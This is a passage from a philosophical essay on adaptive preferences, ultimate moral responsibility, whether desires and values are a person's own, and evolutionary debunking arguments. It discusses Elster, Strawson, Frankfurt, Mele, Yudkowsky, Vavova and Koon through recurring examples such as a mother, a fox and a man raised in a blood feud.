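Elster does not object to every adjustment of this kind. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves not to want what they cannot have, and Elster calls this character planning. Holton comments that "the fox is no Buddhist", since the fox never decided to change what he wanted.

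The difference is surprisingly hard to state exactly. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) considers three suggestions he finds in Elster. One is that only the fox's change of mind is purely causal, but the Buddhist's decision presumably has causes too. Another is that only the fox's change is unconscious, but we seldom decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nothing is wrong with those desires.

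The most promising suggestion is that the Buddhist changes his desires to fit his higher-order desires (desires about what to desire), while a mere drive changes the fox's. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife who has learned to be obedient dislikes washing the dishes, but wants to be rid of this dislike because it is disobedient. If this higher-order desire makes her unconsciously suppress the dislike, she has hardly planned her own character. She may want to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women.

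Colburn himself thinks that the fox's preference depends on an explanation that has to stay hidden from him. The fox could not go on rejecting the grapes for their sourness if he knew that he thought them sour only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn compares him to people in a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Someone who learns about the trick may find other reasons to want ice cream or come to see her desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the trick alone no longer explains what she wants. By contrast, a Buddhist can know why he stopped wanting something and still not want it.

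Elster and Colburn think the history matters because it affects the fox's autonomy, roughly whether his preference is his own. That doesn't tell us whether the preference is good to have. Other philosophers look for a fault in the preference as it is now. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people with adaptive preferences make a reasoning error, because they change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. Dorsey (2017) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if such preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

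We can test Dorsey's claim by imagining two foxes equally indifferent to grapes. One never liked them, and the other stopped liking them when he found he couldn't reach them. If neither would enjoy grapes now, it is hard to see why the second fox should try harder to get some. Holton thinks the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes. If so, that is because he would still enjoy them, which is a fact about him now that his history only makes more likely.

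### Contentment as evidence

Elster was mainly interested in what adaptive preferences mean for public decisions. Utilitarians often measure people's welfare by how far they get what they want. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster points out that by this measure the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expected to go without them. Holton adds that if people's desires adapted completely to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them equally, so their desires could not help a government choose between policies.

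The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to women in poor countries. Some of the women she describes had accepted low wages, or violence from a husband, as a woman's lot. She argues that governments should not take this acceptance as a sign that all is well, and that they should secure things such as health, education and physical safety for everyone, whether or not people have learned to ask for them.

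Defenders of adaptive preferences reply that adapting is often sensible. A pianist who injures her hand may come to love teaching, and it would be insulting to tell her that she must really want to perform. One defence is that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. The pianist would probably pass this test, but so might Friedman's obedient wife. A stricter test could require people to reflect with full information about every alternative, but hardly anyone could pass it.

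Nussbaum and her critics can both be right about these examples. A violent husband harms a wife who puts up with him, and would harm her just as much if she had grown up rich and free. The pianist's work is worth doing, and she enjoys it. How each woman came to have her preference doesn't make her life better or worse now.

A desire's history does affect how much we can learn from someone's contentment. Suppose we start with even odds that an arrangement is good for a woman, and that she would say she was content with probability 0.9 if it were. If she has real alternatives, the probability that she would say so if the arrangement were bad for her might be only 0.2. Her saying so then raises the probability that the arrangement is good from 0.50 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If she has no alternatives and has learned not to complain, the 0.2 might be 0.8, and her saying so raises the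 probability only to about 0.53. These figures are invented, but they show that Parfit's exception applies to one person's preference as well as to widespread agreement.

History matters more directly when somebody uses a person's indifference to justify depriving him of something. Suppose a farmer fences off the vineyard, and neither of the two foxes would enjoy grapes now. The farmer can honestly tell the fox who never liked grapes that the fence has taken nothing from him, but he can't say this to the other fox, who wanted grapes until the fence went up. The foxes now have the same preference, so only its history explains why the farmer can say this to one and not the other. Even here, the history counts because we already think people should not excuse a deprivation by pointing to the resignation it caused.

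In the town where men control the money and most of the women think this is fair, the men likewise cannot defend the arrangement by saying that the women don't mind. The mother also cannot ease her conscience about the sick child by supposing that the child's parents no longer hope for treatment, if they gave up hope only when they heard what it cost.

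## Whether a motivation is one's own, and who answers for it

The mother cares more about her daughter than about other children. Her genes, her parents and the neighbours had largely determined this before she was old enough to have an opinion about it. Her partiality may still be good, but if she had so little say in it, perhaps she deserves no credit for it, and perhaps it isn't really hers.

### The Basic Argument

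Galen Strawson thinks that nobody deserves credit or blame in the fullest sense, whatever they do. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives several versions of what he calls the Basic Argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. You do what you do because of the way you are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain mental respects.
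3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have deliberately made yourself that way.
4. You could do this only if you already had preferences, values or ideals to guide your choice.
5. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, you must have chosen those earlier preferences too, guided by still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices.
7. So nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

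Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Suppose the man who grew up in a feud decides at thirty to stop hating the family in the next valley. He visits them, learns the children's names, and after a year the hatred has gone. We can still ask why he tried when his brother did not. It may be because a schoolteacher had made him curious about other people or because he was born with a milder temper, neither of which he chose.

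Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what kind of responsibility he means. If people have it, then it at least makes sense to suppose that punishing some of them with eternal torment could be just. He thinks most of us believe we have it because of how everyday choices feel. When you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake and someone on the steps of the shop is collecting for Oxfam, what you do next seems entirely up to you. It still seems so even if you accept his argument that no one has this kind of responsibility. But if the argument is right, punishing people for their actions is no more just than punishing them for the natural colour of their hair.

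Some philosophers have accepted the second step and concluded that we do create ourselves. Strawson quotes Kant, who held that a man must make himself good or evil by his own free choice, since otherwise he could not be either. Nietzsche compared the idea of creating oneself to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

*Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism*, a paper inspired by Strawson, describes a God who has always existed. Each of his choices came from his character, and each state of his character came from an earlier choice. The paper argues that even with this infinite past he wouldn't be responsible, because responsibility would pass along the series without ever coming from anywhere.

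Responsibility would therefore have to start with either a choice or a character. A choice that did not come from the person's character has too little to do with him, and he had no control over a character that he did not choose. This dilemma is more troubling than the regress, because it would remain even if a person could make infinitely many choices.

### Why chance does not help

None of this assumes determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Libertarians about free will think determinism is false and that people sometimes act freely as a result. One of them, Robert Kane, holds that we make ourselves in moments of struggle, especially between duty and desire. In his view, the mother at the kitchen table, torn between the orthodontist and the charity, makes an effort to do what she thinks is right, and nothing in the past guarantees whether she will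 succeed. Kane thinks she can be ultimately responsible for the outcome and for the character that such choices help to form.

Suppose each outcome has a probability of one half, and she pays the orthodontist. If we could rerun the world a hundred times from the moment before her decision, she would pay in about fifty of the reruns. Her character, motives and effort up to that moment would be the same every time. Strawson asks why the outcome of her effort isn't simply a matter of luck.

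Kane can reply that she acted for reasons of her own in every case, and that nothing except her own will explains what she did. This distinguishes her from someone whose arm jerks. But she would have had the same reasons and made the same effort if she had given the money away, so they don't explain why she did one rather than the other. Strawson adds that if responsibility depended on determinism being false, we could never know whether anybody was responsible, because no evidence could show that determinism is false.

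Other philosophers imagine a self that is separate from a person's character and considers the desires arising from that character before deciding. Strawson answers that this self's decisions must also result from the way it is, or else partly from chance, so the argument applies to it too.

Kelsey (2008), in *Freedom and Forfeiture*, tries to stop the regress in another way. Kelsey first denies that reasons cause actions, which would make the first step less secure. Kelsey then argues that when two options are equally appealing, taking one and giving up the other are two choices that can explain each other. The mother gives up the donation because she is paying the orthodontist, and pays the orthodontist because she is giving up the donation, so neither choice needs an earlier one to explain it fully. However, if she had sent the money to the charity, the opposite choices would have explained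 each other just as well. We would still not know why she made one pair of choices rather than the other. Explaining each devoted mother by the one before her had the same problem.

### Responsibility without self-creation

Most of Strawson's critics reject the second step. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. On their view, a person can be responsible for what she does without being responsible for the way she is, and she is responsible unless something such as a threat, a hypnotist's command or an obsessive compulsion makes her do it.

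In a later essay, *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson considers opponents who see no need for the word "ultimate", since a normal adult acting without compulsion is already fully responsible. He agrees that they are right in an important sense of "responsible", and denies only that this kind of responsibility could make punishment ultimately just. Randolph Clarke has objected that Strawson gives people too little reason to accept the link between being responsible for an action and being responsible for whatever explains it. Strawson finds the link obvious, but many compatibilists find it obviously false, so the argument tends to persuade people who were already inclined to accept it.

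Strawson's father, Peter Strawson, approached responsibility through feelings such as resentment and gratitude. In *Freedom and Resentment*, he argues that we resent people for showing us ill will or indifference. We stop if we learn that the injury was an accident or that the person was suffering from delusions, but never just because the act had causes, since that may be true of everything anyone does. Parents gradually come to treat a growing child as responsible, and it would be absurd to think they do so because the child's behaviour gradually stops having causes. Peter Strawson thought that we could not give up these attitudes altogether, and that if we could, the sensible question would be whether human life would be better or worse without them.

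This is a good account of how we blame people. If the mother had ignored her daughter for fifteen years, the girl would have every right to resent it, and "I was born cold" would be a poor excuse. The account is less convincing as an answer to the son's question about hell, because even if we can't help resenting people, it doesn't follow that anyone deserves to suffer for ever.

A different response is that ultimate responsibility would not be worth having. Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, points out that a self that chose everything about itself would have to begin with no preferences, so it would have no standard for telling a good choice from a bad one. If it happened to choose well, it would not have done so for any good reason. Klemick prefers a more modest kind of self-shaping, in which we try to put into words what matters most to us, and what we do gradually deepens some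 of our concerns. Strawson could accept all of this, since he thinks ultimate responsibility is impossible, but it gives us less reason to regret that impossibility.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) challenges the assumption that people can choose their values only on the basis of values they already have. Callard describes a student who takes a music course in the hope of coming to love classical music. The student may also want an easy grade or a cultured friend's approval, but these reasons don't fully explain why she takes it, because she would be disappointed if the course gave her nothing else. She is trying to acquire a value she only vaguely understands so far. Callard thinks we should judge the student's efforts by the standards of the person she is trying to become, rather than trace them back to the person she was.

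The mother may have done something similar when she was pregnant. She talked to other parents and practised being patient before she had much idea what it would be like to love her daughter. Callard's account seems to describe accurately how people help form their own values. Strawson can still ask why one student aspired to love music and another didn't, and the answer will include things that neither of them chose. So aspiration makes people partly responsible for their values in an ordinary sense, but not ultimately responsible.

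### Wanting to be moved

Even if nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, some motivations seem more a person's own than others. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, explains the difference with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. Another never considers whether he wants to have his craving. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

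Frankfurt calls a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. The most important kind to him is the "second-order volition", in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take drugs. He would then have a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

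The first addict has a second-order volition against his craving. When he takes the drug, he can truly say that the force that moved him was not his own. The second addict has no second-order volition, so he does not care whether he acts on his craving. Frankfurt calls such creatures "wantons" and counts very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires among them. The third addict acts on the desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it, although he could not have stopped himself.

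On this account, the mother's devotion is her own. She wants to be someone who gets up when her daughter cries out, and she would be alarmed to find herself staying in her chair. Her worry about what the neighbours think of her daughter's teeth may not be hers in the same way. If she wishes the worry had no influence on her, but it is what finally gets her to pick up the phone, she is a little like the unwilling addict.

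This view faces another regress. If a desire is mine because I want to act on it, something must also make that second-order volition mine. If that takes a third-order desire, the third will need a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series without doing so arbitrarily. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because he has already decided that no further questions remain.

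Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that this answer is either arbitrary or relies on something other than higher-order desires. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so they just add to the competing desires in a conflict. A person could be as indifferent to which of his second-order volitions wins as a wanton is to which of his cravings does. Calling a commitment decisive doesn't explain why it represents the person's own standpoint. If commitment is what matters, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action, without forming any desires about his desires.

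Watson thinks the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in doing so. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and aims she would describe, when calm and honest with herself, as making for a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her values move her, but not when other desires move her against them.

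This gives Watson a better way to end the regress. Like Street, he thinks a person can question one of her values only by relying on her other values. So nothing further is needed to make her values hers, because together they are the standpoint from which she judges everything else.

A motivation that comes from upbringing may or may not be one's own. Watson describes someone whose upbringing left him with a strong aversion to divorce, but who now sees no reason to stay married. The aversion may be among his oldest motivations, and he may even express it by calling divorce wicked. It still isn't one of his values, because he no longer thinks it is justified. It would be one if he had thought about his parents' teaching and agreed with it.

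Frankfurt and Watson both later revised their views, as Holton discusses in his lecture notes *Free Will XII*. Frankfurt came to think that a person makes a desire his own by a kind of decision. Watson came to doubt his own account, because he thought people sometimes wholeheartedly do things for fun or thrills that they don't judge to be best. For example, a man who stays out dancing all night before an important meeting may be acting on a desire that is fully his own.

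### Someone else's values

Frankfurt and Watson both judge whether a motivation is someone's own by how her mind is arranged now. Frankfurt says outright that how she came to have her desires is irrelevant. In his view, a person isn't free if a devil or brain scientist keeps controlling her. But if the controller gives her a stable character and then leaves her alone, Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that she may act freely and be morally responsible.

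Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known case against this. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard, and has thought about her values and chosen to live by them. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easygoing, and cares about many things besides philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth values like Ann's overnight. Beth wakes up wanting to work all day, and when she reflects on this desire, she wholeheartedly approves of it. Frankfurt would have to say that Beth's devotion to philosophy is her own in the same way that Ann's is. Mele thinks it is not, because the brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had and bypassed her ability to judge and control what she values.

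This seems right, and it explains why the woman who took a drug to make herself love her newborn is different. She too changed overnight, but she used her own judgement to bring this about. Someone might defend Frankfurt by saying that Beth's values will become hers in time, if she lives with them and can revise them. *Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism* considers a similar reply about responsibility, and objects that time can matter only if a person uses it to make choices. Beth would make those choices with the values the brainwashers gave her.

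John Christman proposed a condition that depends on history but not on whether a person chose her values. In an early version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In a later version, she must not feel alienated from the desire when she reflects on how she came to have it. The later version handles some cases better, such as that of a violinist who is appalled to remember how her father made her practise but still loves the violin. The early version implies that this love is not her own, because she would have resisted the process. The later version can count it as hers, because she does not feel alienated from it.

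Beth is a hard case for Christman too. If she learns what the dean did, she may be horrified, or she may be grateful for the extra hours, because she now cares about philosophy more than anything else. Christman therefore requires that nothing has distorted the person's reflection. This may rule out Beth's gratitude, which comes from the values that the brainwashers planted. But all of us reflect on our upbringing with values that came partly from it, so Christman needs a way to tell the influences that distort a person's judgement from those that merely shape it.

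Ordinary parents are also a problem for Mele, because they give a child values before she can assess them. He can answer that she doesn't yet have an ability to judge for them to bypass, or considered values for them to replace, and that good parents help her develop that ability. The mother's partiality can therefore be her own, even though her parents praised her for looking after her little brother long before she could have questioned it. It also meets Christman's condition, provided that she can remember the praise without feeling that they tricked her. The case of the man from the feud is less clear, because it depends on how he would react to learning that his elders had lied about who burned the barn. Christman would say that his hatred had not been fully his own if he then found it repellent, but that it was if he knew about the lie and didn't care.

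A designer who plans someone's whole life from the beginning is harder to exclude. In a later example of Mele's, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg in a deterministic world, knowing that the resulting boy, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. She never interferes again. Ernie has a normal childhood and thinks about his values as much as anyone does. Diana replaces none of his values and bypasses none of his abilities, so the objection to Beth's treatment doesn't apply to his.

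Philosophers disagree about such cases. *Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism* describes a monster whom Dr Frankenstein creates with a complete adult mind, and who immediately kills a little girl because he enjoys it. The paper argues that he isn't responsible, since he chose nothing about his character. Ernie at least has thirty years to form his. But another boy, Bert, could develop by accident from an identical egg and live an identical life. It is hard to believe that Bert's values would be his own and Ernie's would not, when the only difference is a plan that made no difference to either boy's mind. Either both boys own their values or neither does, and those who think that determinism rules out freedom will say that neither acts freely.

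Under Christman's condition, the answer depends on how Ernie reacts to the news. One man might be shocked for a week and then carry on loving his wife. Another might feel that his whole life had been a performance for somebody else. Their histories would be the same, but only the first man's love would count as his own. The condition takes account of each man's own view of his life, but the second man's reaction may show only that Diana has hurt his pride.

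Diana can be responsible for what Ernie does without making him any less responsible. Frankfurt gives the example of two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for turning on the light, though neither is solely responsible. Similarly, if elders teach a boy to hate and he acts on that hatred at thirty, he and the elders may each be fully but not solely responsible for what he does.

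*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) also discusses the objection that manipulated people can satisfy Frankfurt's conditions. It draws on stories about sophisticated artificial agents and on Greg Egan's "Reasons to Be Cheerful", whose narrator loses the ability to enjoy anything. Surgeons repair his brain with a device built from records of thousands of dead strangers. He can then adjust what he enjoys, but he has to use the likes he inherited to decide what to like. Ordinary people are in a similar position, except that they can't adjust their likes so directly. An artificial agent whose makers gave it its first values is also in a similar position. On Frankfurt's view, those values could be its own if it could reflect on them and wanted to act on them.

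### What people think of a manipulated killer

Philosophers who think manipulation rules out freedom disagree about why. Incompatibilists, who think determinism and freedom can't both exist, often say the victim lacks ultimate control over who he is. They conclude that determinism would make everyone unfree, because no one would have that control. Compatibilists say manipulation usually damages the victim's mind, by feeding him false information or making him act against what he cares about deep down.

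Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, tested which of these explains ordinary people's judgements. In his story, Bill hates Mrs White. After thinking calmly about his desires and values, he decides to kill her, does so, and wholeheartedly endorses it afterwards. In one version, a scientist called Dr Z took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and planned all the major events of his childhood so that Bill would grow up to kill her. In the other, another family adopted Bill before Dr Z could begin, and Bill came to hate Mrs White by coincidence. Sripada recruited 240 people online and gave half of them one version and half the other.

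He then gave another 120 people the version in which Dr Z raises Bill, with an extra paragraph. In that paragraph, Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, was under no irresistible impulse, and had core values that permitted killing her.

| Version of the story | Readers | Agreed that Bill killed of his own free will |
|---|---|---|
| Another family raises Bill | 120 | 91% |
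| Dr Z raises Bill | 120 | 36% |
| Dr Z raises Bill, with the extra paragraph | 120 | 66% |

The extra paragraph changed many people's minds, although Dr Z planned Bill's childhood just as thoroughly in both versions. Sripada also asked all the participants whether Bill had acted on false or limited information, and whether the killing reflected who he really was. In the first study, their answers accounted for 82% of the effect of Dr Z's involvement on judgements about free will. The remaining effect was not statistically significant. Sripada concluded that people deny that Bill is free because they think his mind is impaired, as compatibilists say, and not because he lacks ultimate control.

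The result in the table is strong evidence that many people don't require ultimate control. The 82% is less convincing. Some people may say that the killing didn't reflect the real Bill because they have already decided to excuse him. Two of the three questions about his real self also mention Dr Z. One asks whether Bill killed only because Dr Z wanted him to, and readers of the version in which Dr Z did nothing had an obvious reason to say no. Their answers may partly measure whether Dr Z manipulated Bill, rather than what manipulation did to his mind.

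Other philosophers have criticised this line of research. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, cites critics of Sripada's related work who think that his statistical method is flawed or that his model makes wrong predictions. *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013) replies directly to the study of Bill. The people who read the extra paragraph and those who read that another family had raised Bill also differed by 25 percentage points. Sripada attributes nearly all of this gap to lingering doubts about whether Bill was acting as his real self. An incompatibilist could reply that those doubts express people's thought that someone else made Bill who he is.

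### Choosing a value and having reason for it

If Strawson is right that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, the mother deserves no ultimate credit for loving her daughter, but her daughter needs that love just as much. To justify an attachment, we have to say what is good about it, and "she chose it" is rarely much of an answer. Most of us never chose to think that cruelty is bad. We learned it as children or were inclined to believe it from the start, and we would not have better grounds for believing it if we had started out indifferent and then chosen to believe it.

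Choosing a value doesn't justify it either. Imagine a rich man whose pity for homeless people spoils his walk to work. He thinks it over, decides that he would rather despise them, and trains himself to do so by reading only about beggars who turned out to be frauds. After a year, he feels contempt and is glad of it. Frankfurt would say that the contempt is his own, and Mele would find no brainwashers who had bypassed his judgement. In the ordinary sense, he is far more responsible for his contempt than the mother is for her devotion, but none of this gives him a reason to despise anybody.

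Both kinds of case can occur in the same life. The man from the feud was a child when his elders taught him to hate, and it would be unfair to blame him for learning it. At thirty, he knows that they lied about the barn, and he has met the neighbours' children and seen nothing wrong with them. If he now decides to keep his hatred, he has chosen it in a way he hadn't before, and we may fairly hold that against him. The children did nothing to deserve his hatred, either before or after that choice.

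## Judging values with a mind the same history made

When the man who grew up in a feud turns against his hatred, he relies on his other values. He thinks children should not suffer for what their grandparents did, and he is angry that his elders lied about the barn. But those elders probably also taught him to value fairness and honesty. If the origin of his hatred makes it suspect, he may wonder why he should trust his sense of fairness.

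Anyone who judges the origin of a value, such as a critic who thinks natural selection is a poor source of values, applies a standard that has an origin too. In response to this difficulty, a person could try to step outside all her values and judge them from there. She could instead exempt a few from scrutiny and use them to judge the others, or examine each value with the help of the rest.

### Trying to step outside

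In *Rebelling Within Nature* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls learning about evolutionary psychology as a teenager and deciding to correct whatever evolution had distorted in him. He rejected the wish to help only one's own family or nation, and the wish to win friends' approval by helping, because both had obvious evolutionary explanations. But he kept the wish to help people in general, which evolution explains too. When he asked why people mattered at all, he told himself it was a good guess that they did, and thought no further.

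In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes believing in 1999 that he knew nothing about morality, and so that it might require human extinction. He hoped that a superintelligent machine with no values of its own would find out what was right. But the machine would need a procedure for finding out, and someone who knows nothing about morality has no reason to expect one procedure to work better than another. They also could not recognise the right answer if the machine produced it.

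He now thinks his claim to know nothing made no sense. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that if you think beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, you have no beliefs about beavers at all. Similarly, someone who gives up every belief about right and wrong no longer means anything by "right" and "wrong". They also lose their reason for giving up those beliefs, since concluding that evolution is a bad source of values requires a value judgement.

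Yudkowsky asks how a morality that no human could ever see a reason to accept would differ from a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it. One reader replied that our evolved intuitions are just as arbitrary, because we merely discover them in our DNA rather than on a tablet. The reader is right that having an intuition doesn't make it correct. But a woman who found the tablet could only judge whether she had any reason to obey it by using the intuitions she already had. She could start from them without assuming they were right.

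### Reflection and self-certifying claims

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argues against putting anything beyond question, though he is writing mainly about beliefs. If nobody can step outside all her values, the man from the feud might exempt loyalty to his family from question, and then judge everything else by it. Yudkowsky rejects such exemptions. He begins by asking why he expects the sun to rise tomorrow. It has always risen before, but that is a reason only if the future will resemble the past, and our evidence for that also comes from the past.

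Observations cannot settle such questions without some prior assumption. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn without replacement and get three red and six white. If you think the urn's maker chose a probability of red at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then used it for each ball, the chance that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. If you think the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven red and four white remain, so the chance is 7/11. Yudkowsky imagines creatures whose assumptions make them expect something less the more often it happens. When this way of reasoning keeps failing, they take the failures as evidence that it will work next time.

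He responds by continuing to ask questions with the mind he has. When he asks whether to trust his brain, he finds reason to doubt it, since it evolved for life on the savanna rather than for mathematics. He also finds some reason to trust it, since natural selection would soon have eliminated creatures who always expected the opposite of what experience suggested. He has to use his brain to reach both conclusions, but he asks, "What else could I possibly use?" He thinks this is quite different from declaring that an assumption needs no examination, because he is still examining the assumption while relying on it.

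To show that he is not defending circular arguments in general, he imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One states that everything on the sheet is true, and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If the sheet could justify its own claims, you could learn all about the universe by writing sentences in your living room with the blinds drawn. We reject this because we can see that nothing connects the sentences to helium.

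Believing the Bible because it describes itself as the word of God has the same fault, since any reason to doubt the Bible is also a reason to doubt that description. Yudkowsky adds that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, its claim to divine origin would deserve more attention. A source can earn some trust by being right about things we can check for ourselves.

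The line between reflection and circularity is still not very clear. In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky admits that he has not worked out exactly how they differ. He also denies that consistency is a sign of truth. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with each other, but so will a fantasy map and four copies of it.

### Whether values can have the same defence

His point that we have nothing else to judge with applies to values at least as well as to beliefs. He observes that people who lose their faith notice, while still religious, that God does not answer the prayers of people who deserve it. They don't first empty their minds and assess religion from outside. People usually give up values the same way. The man from the feud can turn against his hatred because he already thinks that lying is wrong and that children are not to blame for a fire they never saw.

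Some values are also self-certifying. Suppose his elders had taught him that a man must live by the family's code, and that even questioning the code is dishonourable. The second rule protects the first, just as the first sentence on the sheet of paper protects the claim about helium. Anything that makes him doubt the code should also make him doubt the rule against questioning it.

But Yudkowsky's reason for trusting his brain applies less well to values. Creatures who always expected the opposite of what experience suggested would walk off cliffs, so selection tends to remove them. Darwin's bees think it a duty to kill their brothers, and they thrive. If their values are false, nothing that happens to them will reveal it. Unlike a belief about the world, which experience can contradict, a value usually fails only when it conflicts with something else the person values.

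How much she gains by examining each value against the rest therefore depends on how good her values were to begin with. Suppose eleven of her values bear on a question that has a right answer. If each independently has a 0.7 probability of supporting that answer, a majority will support it with probability about 0.92. If each has only a 0.3 probability, the figure for the majority falls to about 0.08. In this simple model, reflection improves a good set of values and makes a bad set worse, and she can't tell which kind she has by examining her own values. Values she learned in one home are also not independent, so adding more of them would help less than these figures suggest.

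Yudkowsky advises judging emotions by their effects rather than their source. For a mother's love, this means thinking about what it does and asking whether that seems good. The advice is sensible for the mother, but it slightly overstates the case against looking at sources. The man from the feud, for example, learned something important when he found out who had lied to him.

### What a debunker may assume

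In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova argues that nobody judging our values from outside could discover that selection has distorted nearly all of them. Yet someone who argues that it has seems to be judging them from outside.

She puts the burden of proof on the debunker, as her principle about independent reasons did in Cohen's case, and compares this to treating beliefs as innocent until someone proves them guilty. A stricter standard would discredit our senses too, and with them the theory of evolution. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

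1. To show that selection led us astray, a debunker must show that the evaluative beliefs that helped our ancestors differ from the true ones.
2. To show this, she must know something about which evaluative beliefs are true.
3. If she sets aside all her evaluative beliefs, she knows nothing about this. For all she can tell, the beliefs that helped our ancestors are exactly the true ones.
4. If she keeps some, such as the belief that racism is wrong, she can argue that selection misled us about outsiders. But then we may also keep the belief that pain is bad, and selection favoured that belief too.
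5. So she either cannot show that selection led us astray or can show it only for some of our values.

The debunker's position is even worse if she also targets beliefs about what counts as a reason to believe something. We think the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat is a reason to expect the next one to do the same. Selection presumably favoured this way of thinking because it helped people avoid being eaten. If this origin discredits our beliefs about evidence, the debunker cannot offer evidence that we are mistaken.

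Street would reply that she is arguing against objectivism, not our values. Vavova answers that Street must still show that our values would be unjustified if objectivism were true, and that to do that, she must give objectivists good reason to think their values are mistaken.

Vavova argues that, in general, the more beliefs a debunking argument attacks, the weaker it is, because it leaves people with fewer beliefs to judge it by. Arguments that attack only a few beliefs can work well. For example, studies have found that people who read identical CVs prefer candidates with stereotypically white names. Since we already think that a name has no bearing on how well someone will do a job, we have good reason to distrust our own choices between CVs, even if we don't know how the preference evolved.

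### Aliens and roulette

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that we can learn that we are bad judges of a subject without knowing anything about it. In Koon's example, a child named Luke has a disease that makes him insensitive to moral considerations. He hears the word "morality" on television and asks his mother whether he is a good judge of it, and she tells him he isn't. He now has good reason to distrust his moral judgements, although he still has no idea what morality is.

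Luke's mother presumably knows something about morality herself, so this example does not show that a debunker could manage without any moral knowledge. Koon's other examples are better for that purpose. Koon thinks we should stop trusting our moral judgements if we discovered that aliens had implanted all our moral instincts at birth to make us obedient slaves and consumers, or had chosen them at random as an experiment. Someone might object that obedience could be the highest good, in which case the aliens have improved us. Koon answers that suspending judgement about morality leaves this possibility open but gives it no more weight than many others.

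Koon thinks natural selection resembles the aliens in both versions of the story. It favored moral instincts that made our ancestors cooperate, and it shaped those instincts partly by chance. Koon suggests that a slight change in our ancestors' surroundings could have given us very different moral instincts, just as a slight change in the speed of a roulette wheel sends the ball to a different number. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are much more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but did not live south of it, where bonobos evolved. This explanation is about ape behavior, so it is only indirect evidence about how easily human moral beliefs could have been different.

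Koon also responds to the objection that debunkers undermine their own beliefs about evidence. In Koon's example, Eric forms opinions on several moral questions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all reasoning about what people ought to do or believe. He decides to suspend judgement on those questions. The drug also gives him reason to distrust this decision, since it rests on a view about what he ought to believe. But it would be absurd for him to conclude that his moral opinions are therefore fine.

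These examples show that a debunker doesn't always have to know which values are true. She may only need to show that whatever produced our values did so regardless of whether they were true, which leaves us with no idea how close they are to the truth. Vavova could correctly reply that having no idea is different from having reason to think we are mistaken, but it would be odd to remain confident after learning about the aliens.

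However, suspending judgement is a less complete answer for values than for beliefs. Someone can suspend judgement about the number of stars and leave the matter there, but when the mother hears her daughter cry out, she has to get up or stay in her chair, and being agnostic about parental duty doesn't tell her which to do. Koon's argument applies only if morality is objective, so the mother can also escape it as Street does, by giving up objectivism.

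### No neutral place to stand

Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, argues that people who use the origins of beliefs to attack whole areas of thought want a neutral standpoint from which to judge them. They present their arguments as science or common sense, but every plausible version depends on a disputed philosophical premise about knowledge or evidence, and people's acceptance of that premise has a history too.

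One version relies on the premise that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. A critic might say that the mother's belief about her duty to her daughter fails this test, because her upbringing would have given her that belief even if it were false. But your belief that you are not a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, also fails, since you would still hold it if you were one. Many philosophers reject the premise for this reason. Srinivasan cites a study in which Westerners were more likely than South Asians to accept sceptical arguments about brains in vats. If the influence of culture discredits moral judgements, it should also discredit a Westerner's attraction to this premise.

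The same difficulty affects Koon's argument, which depends on the disputed principle that we should give up beliefs when independent evidence suggests we are unreliable.

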